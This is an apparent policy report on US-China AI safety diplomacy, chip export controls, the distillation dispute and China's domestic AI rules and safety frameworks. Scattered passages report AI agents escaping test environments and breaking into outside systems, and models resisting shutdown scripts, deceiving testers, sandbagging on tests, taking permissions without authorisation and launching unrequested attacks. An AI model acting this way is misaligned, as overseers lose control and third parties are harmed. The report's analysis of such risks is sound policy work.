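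China's choice of institution has shifted since 2023. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China looked to the UN framework for a body to govern AI, and in its 2025 Action Plan it backed two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The World AI Cooperation Organization is independent of the UN, although its founding agreement includes a promise to uphold the UN Charter and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China is one of several powerful members of the UN, whereas it recruited the new organisation's founders and will host it.

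Those founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The United States and Britain are not among them. The organisation could spread Chinese technical standards and training, but without the United States it can't produce an agreement on frontier AI between the countries that build most of it.

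Xi called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South", and all the specific offers in the Shanghai speech were to developing countries. China promised 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. Xi offered nothing as specific on safety, such as a budget for joint research or a model for foreign experts to test. The resources China committed are evidence that it wants to lead developing countries on AI, but only weak evidence that it wants shared safety rules.

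The sums are modest, though, and they don't make the leadership motive a pretext. Building capacity was the governments' first priority in the UN's consultations, and China is offering to help with it. But capacity building and risk compete for space on the agenda. Risk was on the programme at a 2025 ministerial meeting in Shanghai with more than 30 other countries and international organisations, but Concordia AI noticed that the official summary emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

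### Is safety a route to American chips?

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, gives the most sceptical account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay published ahead of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. He argues that Beijing regards safety talks as a chance to obtain technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the only formal US-China AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire adds that China has a long record of refusing substantive arms control, and that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

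Xi's Shanghai speech gives this account some support. The passage on AI risk ends with a call to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a phrase Chinese officials use to complain about US export controls. Xi calls for keeping AI under human control in the same paragraph, which suggests that Beijing sees export controls and AI safety as connected.

But the order of events doesn't fit McGuire's account well. The essay states that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue". Gewirtz, from the same administration, recalls that Washington pushed hard for talks and Beijing rebuffed it at first, partly because Beijing resented the export controls. A government that saw safety talks as a way to get chips would have had little reason to turn down the first invitations. Sheehan also thought the Americans were the ones pressing to discuss AI in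 May 2026, but stressed that this was an interpretation of events, not inside information.

China's treatment of the chips it can buy also complicates McGuire's claim. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began deciding case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Yet by the May summit, Nvidia had reportedly shipped no H200s to China because the Communist Party restricted purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Gewirtz argues that Chinese regulators fear giving Washington leverage. Beijing may still want better chips than the H200, or the equipment to make its own,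 but it seems unwilling to take American chips on just any terms, contrary to a simple version of McGuire's claim.

McGuire's evidence is stronger for direct talks than for declarations. Chinese diplomats can raise chips in a closed meeting and hope for something in return, but nobody at a summit with dozens of other countries can offer them an export licence. Signing in New Delhi did not relax any US controls, and Chinese officials are unlikely to have expected it to.

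The remaining explanation is that signing requires little of China. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing eventually saw "little downside" in discussing AI safety, and the declarations require even less than a discussion does. This explains why nothing stopped China from signing, but not why it chose to sign, since staying away also requires little. Nor does it explain the effort China put into a new organisation in Shanghai. It does predict that China will stop signing when texts become more demanding, and the only case so far that fits is the Seoul statement, which China did not sign.

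### Washington's changing reasons

The Biden administration argued for shared statements on the grounds that neither country could deal with some AI dangers alone. McGuire, though sceptical, agrees that a non-state group using an AI model to build a biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries, and that dealing with this risk over the long term would require cooperation. But the administration pursued shared statements while tightening the chip controls that Beijing most resented, so a Chinese official could reasonably have suspected that Washington wanted to talk about safety to make its lead look responsible. McGuire recommends keeping export controls off the agenda of any safety dialogue while using them to widen the US lead, which would do little to calm that suspicion.

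The second Trump administration at first rejected AI safety as a subject. Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked it, in Gewirtz's words. The United States did not want a safety dialogue with China, so one had no chance. During this period, the United States refused to sign the statement in Paris and endorsed a text in New Delhi that left safety out.

Washington's attitude changed that spring. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos, because of its advanced hacking ability. Gewirtz believes that the company's briefings made the administration take safety more seriously, because officials realised that a dangerous capability already existed and the United States was vulnerable to it. On this account, the change took about a month and did not result from any declaration, including those the United States had signed at three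 summits.

The new interest was in China as a source of danger. If Chinese laboratories are nine months behind, as the podcast's host Jordan Schneider put it, then one of them will have a model comparable to Mythos in nine months, and criminals anywhere might exploit it. Sheehan argued that this gives the United States a selfish reason to help China test its models, because Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks is far below the American level. Sheehan also raised the objection that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can help a laboratory build it, but thought the two sides could still share fairly general information about their methods.

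The turn was also limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects American statements that treat AI as a race, including Trump's declaration in September 2026, five months after Mythos, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It argues that this attitude could push both countries to neglect safety and could provoke the race it describes, because China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". McGuire would answer that Beijing's AI priorities come mainly from its fear of falling further behind. Both could be right, since a country can work hard to catch up with a rival's products without having decided to build a machine far more intelligent than people. If that is China's position, it would have more to gain from a rule against building such a machine than from a rule against catching up.

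According to CSIS, each government wants the best commercial models in order to win the competition, but fears that those models will create security threats it can't manage. A declaration about frontier risks addresses that fear without limiting the competition, so both can sign it.

### Chips and rented computing

The United States has loosened and tightened its chip controls within a single year. Ten months after the Commerce Department began to consider some sales case by case, it released a rule aimed at Chinese companies' rental of American chips in other countries' data centres. US limits on shipments to China had not covered these rentals.

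The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, which is a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Linked data centres count together. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

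The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule is a licence requirement, not a ban. Companies have 90 days to adjust. They now also need licences to ship chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. Indonesia and Brazil are both founding members of China's new AI organisation, so Beijing can raise the rule with them.

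The department says the rule brings remote access into line with its existing limits on physical shipments. Rush Doshi, another former China director on Biden's National Security Council, instead attributed the rule to a controversy over Nvidia's former chief executive. The rule's stated purpose is to keep American computing power from restricted countries, which has little to do with safety in the sense of the Bletchley Declaration.

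China responded within a day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to the state news agency's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). The commerce ministry objected that the restrictions "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Washington had released the rule two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi planned to meet. The rule thus gave Chinese officials a new reason to bring up chip restrictions whenever Americans wanted to discuss AI safety.

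### The distillation dispute

A lab short of chips can still train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In the simplest case, developers send thousands of hard questions to an American model, keep the good answers and use them as training examples. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

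In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes billions of tokens (fragments of text) extracted through millions of requests. The companies allegedly used networks of intermediaries to evade geographic restrictions and breached the American developers' terms of use. The agencies believe the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so their complaint is about access and scale.

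The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The general charge of distillation is better supported, because Chinese researchers describe the practice in their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found researchers at Chinese military and security-linked institutions using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Such findings help explain why Washington treats distillation as a security matter as well as a commercial one.

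China rejects the accusation. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). US officials had already raised the subject privately in Chengdu in July, where their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. The Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete. Their defence is partly right, since distillation is not illegal and developers elsewhere use it too, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disguised access.

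The dispute makes even modest technical cooperation on safety harder. American companies have a reason to reveal less about their models, and the agencies advise them to subtly alter the models' answers when they suspect distillation. Chip limits make distillation more attractive to Chinese laboratories, because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times. Each government can cite the other's response as proof of bad faith.

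### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited or restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks among the world's ten best on measures such as performance, use or safety. The draft was open for comment for a month, but companies had to start registering such exports immediately.

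China's commerce ministry gave safety as its reason for the proposed revision of export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The ministry also described the revision as routine management not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

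If China enforces the controls strictly, they will hurt its own companies, which makes them better evidence of concern about misuse than a signature. The Straits Times expects them to hamper laboratories that are training ever larger models and looking for customers abroad. But the controls also protect trade secrets, and ChinaTalk describes the list as technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The treatment of open-weight models also suggests that misuse is not Beijing's main concern. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. A government worried above all about terrorists and criminals would restrict open-weight models first, because anyone can download their parameters and their release cannot be undone.

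The draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in a 2023 executive order by Biden, and China's commerce ministry acknowledged that it had looked at international practice. No summit declaration contains such a figure. Chinese officials seem to have learned it from American rules, which suggests that ideas about frontier risk can spread between the two countries without a joint statement.

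The draft also weakens China's complaint that Washington overstretches national security. Three months after Xi made that complaint in Shanghai and called for openness, Chinese ministries cited security to justify restricting Chinese models. Washington had gone further in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, though it later lifted the order, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. Both governments now treat their best models as strategic goods.

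### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far China trails the American frontier range from about three months to eight, largely because they measure different things. McGuire puts the gap at eight months without explaining how. Two newer estimates explain their methods. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a set of benchmarks and found China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured only cybersecurity and found a gap of six to seven months for open-weight models in general, the best of which are Chinese.

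| Estimate | What it compares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months (December 2026) | Best Chinese open-weight model and best public closed models | Benchmark scores, calculated by Raschka |
| 6 to 7 months (October 2026) | Open-weight models and the frontier in cybersecurity | Epoch AI's assessment of cyber ability |
| 8 months (around May 2026) | China and the United States overall | McGuire, no method given |
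| "Mere months" (May 2026) | Leading US and Chinese models | CSIS, a judgement that weighs chip limits against distillation |

The shortest estimate of China's lag behind the United States is probably too low. Public comparisons leave out the stronger models that American laboratories keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Distillation may also raise a model's scores on familiar tasks more than its ability on new ones.

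The gap in computing power is much wider. By October 2026, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2×10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI figures cited by ChinaTalk. That is a fifth of the threshold in China's draft rule. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese companies have stayed close with far fewer resources by designing models efficiently, renting chips and using distillation. Washington is now trying to block the chip rentals and distillation.

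The size of the gap between American and Chinese models affects what each government would sign. McGuire argues that Beijing won't accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, and a three-month gap would encourage that belief more than an eight-month one. A smaller gap is also more dangerous to the United States, because less time passes between an American discovery and a Chinese model that anyone can download. It therefore gives Washington more reason to want Chinese models tested and Beijing less reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

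## Did China's AI rules change because of what it signed?

China regulated AI before it signed any declaration on AI safety, and its binding rules still deal mainly with what AI systems show to the public. Since the Bletchley summit, Chinese officials have written in growing detail about loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, but nearly all of this is voluntary guidance. There is little evidence that the declarations caused even that change. Bletchley's clearest effect in China was helping to create a new association of experts, which has no power over developers.

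The force of a Chinese rule depends on who issues it and in what form. The national legislature passes laws, and ministries and regulators issue "measures" and "provisions" that also bind companies. National standards can be mandatory or voluntary. Frameworks, guides and technical documents are not binding, although regulators often turn them into standards later. Many of the main texts on AI come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, and TC260, a committee that writes technical standards under the CAC's guidance.

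### What was in force before Bletchley

When Chinese officials went to Bletchley in November 2023, the CAC already had three sets of binding AI rules in force. The oldest, from March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees. Companies must file details of algorithms that could influence public opinion, and must let users turn off personalised recommendations. The second set, from January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio and video that AI has made or altered. Providers must label content that could mislead the public and remind users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice.

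The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, matter most for frontier models. Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, says in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that they require every public-facing product to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that incites people to undermine China's sovereignty or that harms its image. Companies must also register their algorithms for review before launch. Sacks thinks the review is mainly meant to check whether a model obeys China's censorship rules.

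The measures do apply to training. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, points out that companies have duties over training data and its annotation, and that regulators can inspect both data and algorithms. But these duties apply only to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trains a model purely for its own use is not covered, however capable the model is. Loss of control could begin while a model is still used only internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

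Two other Chinese texts from before the Bletchley summit came closer to the subject. In September 2021 a government expert committee published voluntary ethical norms for AI, which say that people must be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control. In October 2023 ministries published binding rules on ethics review in science. These require a second review by outside experts for certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger people's safety or health. The summit was therefore not the source of either idea.

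### Binding law since Bletchley

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, as one item in a long decision on reform. The decision gives officials a task but requires nothing of developers. Its meaning is also unclear, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) explains that in China the word has more often meant public safety and social stability than protection from loss of control, cyber operations or weapons. Officials could cite the passage to justify either testing frontier models or tightening censorship.

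China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to include AI, and the revision took effect on 1 January 2026. The law now supports AI research and calls for better ethics rules, closer monitoring of risks and stronger safety oversight, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, found no new legal requirements in the AI clause.

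New rules on reporting incidents may matter more in practice, even though they were written for cybersecurity in general. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* treats them as part of the same update of China's cybersecurity rules. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. A company whose AI agent broke into someone else's systems would probably have to report it, but foreign governments might never hear about it.

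In 2025 TC260 also produced a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. It is voluntary, and Concordia AI found that it mentions frontier risks only briefly.

The ethics review measures of April 2026 apply the older science rules specifically to AI. In the August 2025 draft, the industry ministry asked institutions that develop AI to set up committees to check, among other things, whether people can control a system and intervene in it. Before Bletchley, China had introduced a second review for highly autonomous systems, and the draft kept it. An ethics committee can send a project back, but it usually belongs to the institution whose project it reviews.

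The rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, have had a more visible effect on companies. The CAC published a draft in late 2025, and the final version bars virtual partners for minors, according to the title of AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Sacks visited China in the summer of 2026 and heard from many technology companies that were worried about complying. Some had removed their companion products from app stores. The CAC is therefore willing to impose rules that hurt AI companies' business, but these rules are meant to prevent self-harm and suicide, which are not among the frontier risks in the Bletchley Declaration.

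China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, published five months before Bletchley, and again in 2024, but dropped it in 2025. A law therefore looked less likely after China signed than before. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 bills it intended to submit that year was an AI law, according to The National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Legal scholars have written their own drafts, which have no official status. One from 2025 added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews, AI Safety in China reports.

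Known enforcement cases also concern content. People's Daily reports that police detained a man in Jiangsu province for using AI to invent a story about two officials being punished, and that two people in Shanghai received prison sentences of four years and 18 months for building an app that produced obscene content. The Shanghai defendants have appealed.

| Date | Text | Force | What a developer must do | Loss of control, biological or cyber misuse |
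|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Binding | File influential algorithms, let users opt out | No |
| January 2023 | Rules on deep synthesis | Binding | Label synthetic content | No |
| August 2023 | Generative AI measures | Binding | Follow content and data rules, undergo review before some launches | Mainly content |
| July 2024 | Central Committee decision | Party policy | Nothing directly | Not named |
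| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | Nothing | Yes, in growing detail |
| 2025 | Emergency response guide | Guidance | Nothing | Briefly |
| January 2026 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Nothing new under the AI clause | Only general wording on risk |
| April 2026 | AI ethics review measures | Binding | Put projects through an ethics review | Human control, in the 2025 draft |
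| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Policy guidelines | Improve the ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | "Operational loss of control" |
| Being drafted | Standard on AI agent safety | Mandatory once adopted | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

### Three versions of the safety framework

Chinese thinking on frontier risks has changed most visibly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and suggests technical and administrative responses. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024, during the national Cybersecurity Week. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the framework to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST. Many of China's leading AI policy experts helped write version 2.0, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so it also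 shows what a broad group of insiders could agree on.

In version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This was the first explicit scenario of its kind in an official Chinese safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The committee also listed help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration because it set out goals and principles, and compares version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

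Version 2.0 added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario and introduced a principle of preventing loss of control. Its suggested remedies include circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. The section on weapons also became more precise. TC260 warned that terrorists could obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and advised developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. It recognised that criminals could build "malicious models" from open-source ones, but proposed only that the assessment of flaws spreading from such models "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer found this remedy unsatisfying.

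By September 2026 the committee was describing the behaviour of existing models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists risks including models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box on unexpected behaviour cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

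The cybersecurity section changed in a similar way. TC260 still worries that AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex attacks using ordinary language. It now also describes agents that break the rules while pursuing a legitimate task and launch an attack nobody asked for. In the preface, the committee notes that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control.

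| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself and seek power | The same danger after a sudden leap in intelligence | Existing models resist shutdown and deceive testers; AI begins to improve itself |
| Cyber misuse | People use AI to automate attacks | Criminals train malicious models from open-source ones | Agents also start attacks on their own |
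| Typical remedy | General principles and countermeasures | Circuit breakers, sensitive data kept out of training | Safety checks during training, a separate framework for agents |
| Legal force | None | None | None |

The most recent signal on biological misuse came from the regulator, the CAC. AI Safety in China reported on 10 September that the CAC had flagged AI-related biological risks and loss of control shortly before TC260 released version 3.0.

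Safety is still one aim among several in version 3.0. TC260 makes innovation the "first priority" among its principles and lists other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk, alongside vulnerabilities in chips and software. It also wants to study shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. That wording is closer to the Bletchley text than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts is. But developers can ignore the framework without breaking any law, and Zhao notes that it gives outside evaluators no legal right to follow a model's training.

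In China, guidance can quickly become binding. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. AI Safety in China found that the plans for standards also covered frontier risks. But the standards that Sheehan and Singer cited as already in effect by October 2025 covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which Chinese rules had required in some form since January 2023. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

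AI agents could be the first case where China sets a mandatory standard for a frontier risk. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, described it as the first of its kind in the world in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the same Reuters article. The standard would be the clearest sign yet that Chinese concern about loss of control can lead to a binding requirement, but only if the final text covers more than data leaks and faulty permissions. A 90-page TC260 report on agents, which identifies 11 threats, concentrated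 on such everyday operational problems.

### Do regulators still put content first?

Visitors from the Asia Society, an American organisation, came away from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin found that the authorities were still focused mainly on information security and content, and that contacts close to the regulators defined safety in those terms. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control over AI were unlikely to win support, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists had better prospects.

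Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought this was beginning to change. He called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". But he spent much of the visit with the institutions that study frontier risks, while Graylin asked what regulators and laboratories do from day to day. Even Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably the country's most capable tester of frontier models, can demand access to other companies' models before release.

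Stronger evidence for Triolo's view came six weeks later. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape from test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems. The CAC enforces the content rules, which makes the warning more significant than one from a university. A report linked to the CAC followed the same month. Sacks writes that a reader could mistake it for an American or European safety memo, since it lists risks ranging from attacks on power and transport to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and calls for evaluation before deployment.

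In November, the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

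Other officials and state-affiliated researchers have different priorities. According to Sacks, in September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI's threat to the Party as "cognitive warfare" and worried about hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours. AI Safety in China reports that in late 2025 a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

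Graylin's account still fits the binding rules better. Official statements about loss of control have changed considerably since July, but a company launching a chatbot in China still faces a review aimed mainly at politically sensitive answers.

### CnAISDA, China's answer to the safety institutes

In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain CnAISDA's origins. Unlike the original British and American institutes, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone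 number are at Tsinghua.

Much of the association's standing comes from three well-connected people. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Xue Lan advises the State Council. The association's leaders say that the government supports them, and Singer and colleagues find this credible. The exact relationship is unclear.

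CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions. It also advises the government, but shows few signs of testing models itself or taking on other domestic duties. Some of its members do test models, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of that work hard to judge. A sceptic would call this commitment symbolic, because China joined discussions about frontier safety without placing any new burden on its developers. Singer and colleagues largely share this view of the government's motives, and think it backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

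They are more hopeful about the people involved. Several of CnAISDA's experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe, and the association gives them a better platform abroad and at home. Professors in China often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, so an adviser who hears a new argument at a foreign meeting may be able to pass it on. On this reading, representing China abroad could eventually help the association change policy at home.

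Before the Shanghai conference of July 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed a test: whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety there, and whether concrete commitments would follow. The conference's action plan had no clear government body behind it, and Xi did not speak there about loss of control until a year later. The leaders' attention has therefore grown faster than their commitments, and neither can be traced to CnAISDA with any confidence. Geopolitechs expected the new World AI Cooperation Organization to become China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy. That would reduce the role of CnAISDA's experts in such diplomacy, which is CnAISDA's main purpose.

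### Did the declarations cause any of it?

In its notice for version 2.0, the CAC presented the first framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's own proposal of October 2023. The notice for version 3.0, carried in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), gives the same origin for the two earlier frameworks and describes the new one as a response to recent trends in AI. Neither notice mentions Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi, though the drafters might have cited a declaration if it had shaped the frameworks. For international cooperation, TC260 names the World AI Cooperation Organization.

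This is not conclusive. Chinese officials have little to gain at home from crediting a British summit. China also published its Initiative just before Bletchley and may have written it partly with the summit in mind, much as some IMF members may have changed policy because they were about to accept Article VIII. But nobody has produced a draft or interview showing that China did this.

The wording of the Chinese texts is a better clue. In version 3.0, TC260 repeats almost word for word what Xi said in Shanghai about keeping AI under human control. The ethical norms of 2021 had already set that aim, so the general aim is Chinese and older than any of the declarations.

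In September 2024, ten months after Bletchley, TC260 first described AI that copies itself and seeks power. But the Bletchley Declaration contains nothing so specific. The closest match among the summit texts is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which includes a warning about models that copy themselves, and China did not sign it. TC260's experts may well have read that statement or the research behind it, but China clearly did not have to sign it for these ideas to enter Chinese guidance.

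The later summits also don't fit the idea that the declarations changed China's rules. The declarations China signed became vaguer about danger, while TC260's guidance became more specific every year. If the declarations had shaped the guidance, it should have become vaguer too.

Domestic politics explains the binding rules better than the declarations do. In a 2023 Carnegie paper on how China makes AI regulations, Sheehan described four influences: real-world problems, Party ideology, debate among experts, and the ministries that turn ideas into rules. For instance, after a magazine investigation caused public anger, the 2022 algorithm rules protected delivery workers from unreasonable schedules. Sacks similarly says that more recent rules often follow incidents inside China because the Party needs to look responsive. Officials may also tighten rules to protect Chinese technology. In July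 2026, they were considering stricter reviews before release because they feared that rivals could use Chinese models against China, according to The Standard's *China tightens DeepSeek and other AI models*.

Foreign research and accidents are the most likely cause of China's recent focus on the risk of losing control of AI. TC260 cites industry reports and tests as the basis for its warnings about deception and autonomous attacks, and all three behaviours in its first box had made news outside China. Wang's speech came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and after the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a British government test environment in August. These events would have alarmed Chinese regulators whether or not China had signed anything.

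Chinese scientists helped such evidence reach officials. Singer and colleagues found that a small group of them began raising concerns about AI safety in the late 2010s, well before the summits. Sheehan also told ChinaTalk that official attention had grown with the technology and the work of domestic advocates. Bletchley had some influence too. Singer and colleagues argue that including senior Chinese figures in the summit, and in a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI, made safety a more legitimate policy subject in China. After Britain and America set up their institutes, the same internationally connected experts built CnAISDA. Without the summit, they would have had no foreign institutes to match and a weaker case for official backing. The invitation and contacts seem to have mattered more than the text China signed.

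The summit also had an indirect effect through research. In May 2026, Chinese experts cited the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley, when they argued that China and the United States should lead on AI governance, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. They also pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model, so the report was only part of their evidence. This effect is real but hard to measure, and it has not yet produced a binding rule.

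The mandatory standard for AI agents should make the causes easier to see. Drafts of Chinese national standards normally come with notes explaining the drafters' choices and discussing related foreign standards. If those notes cite the international report or test methods that China discussed with other governments, they would be the first documentary evidence linking the summits to a legal duty on Chinese developers.

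## Have AI companies kept the safety promises they signed?

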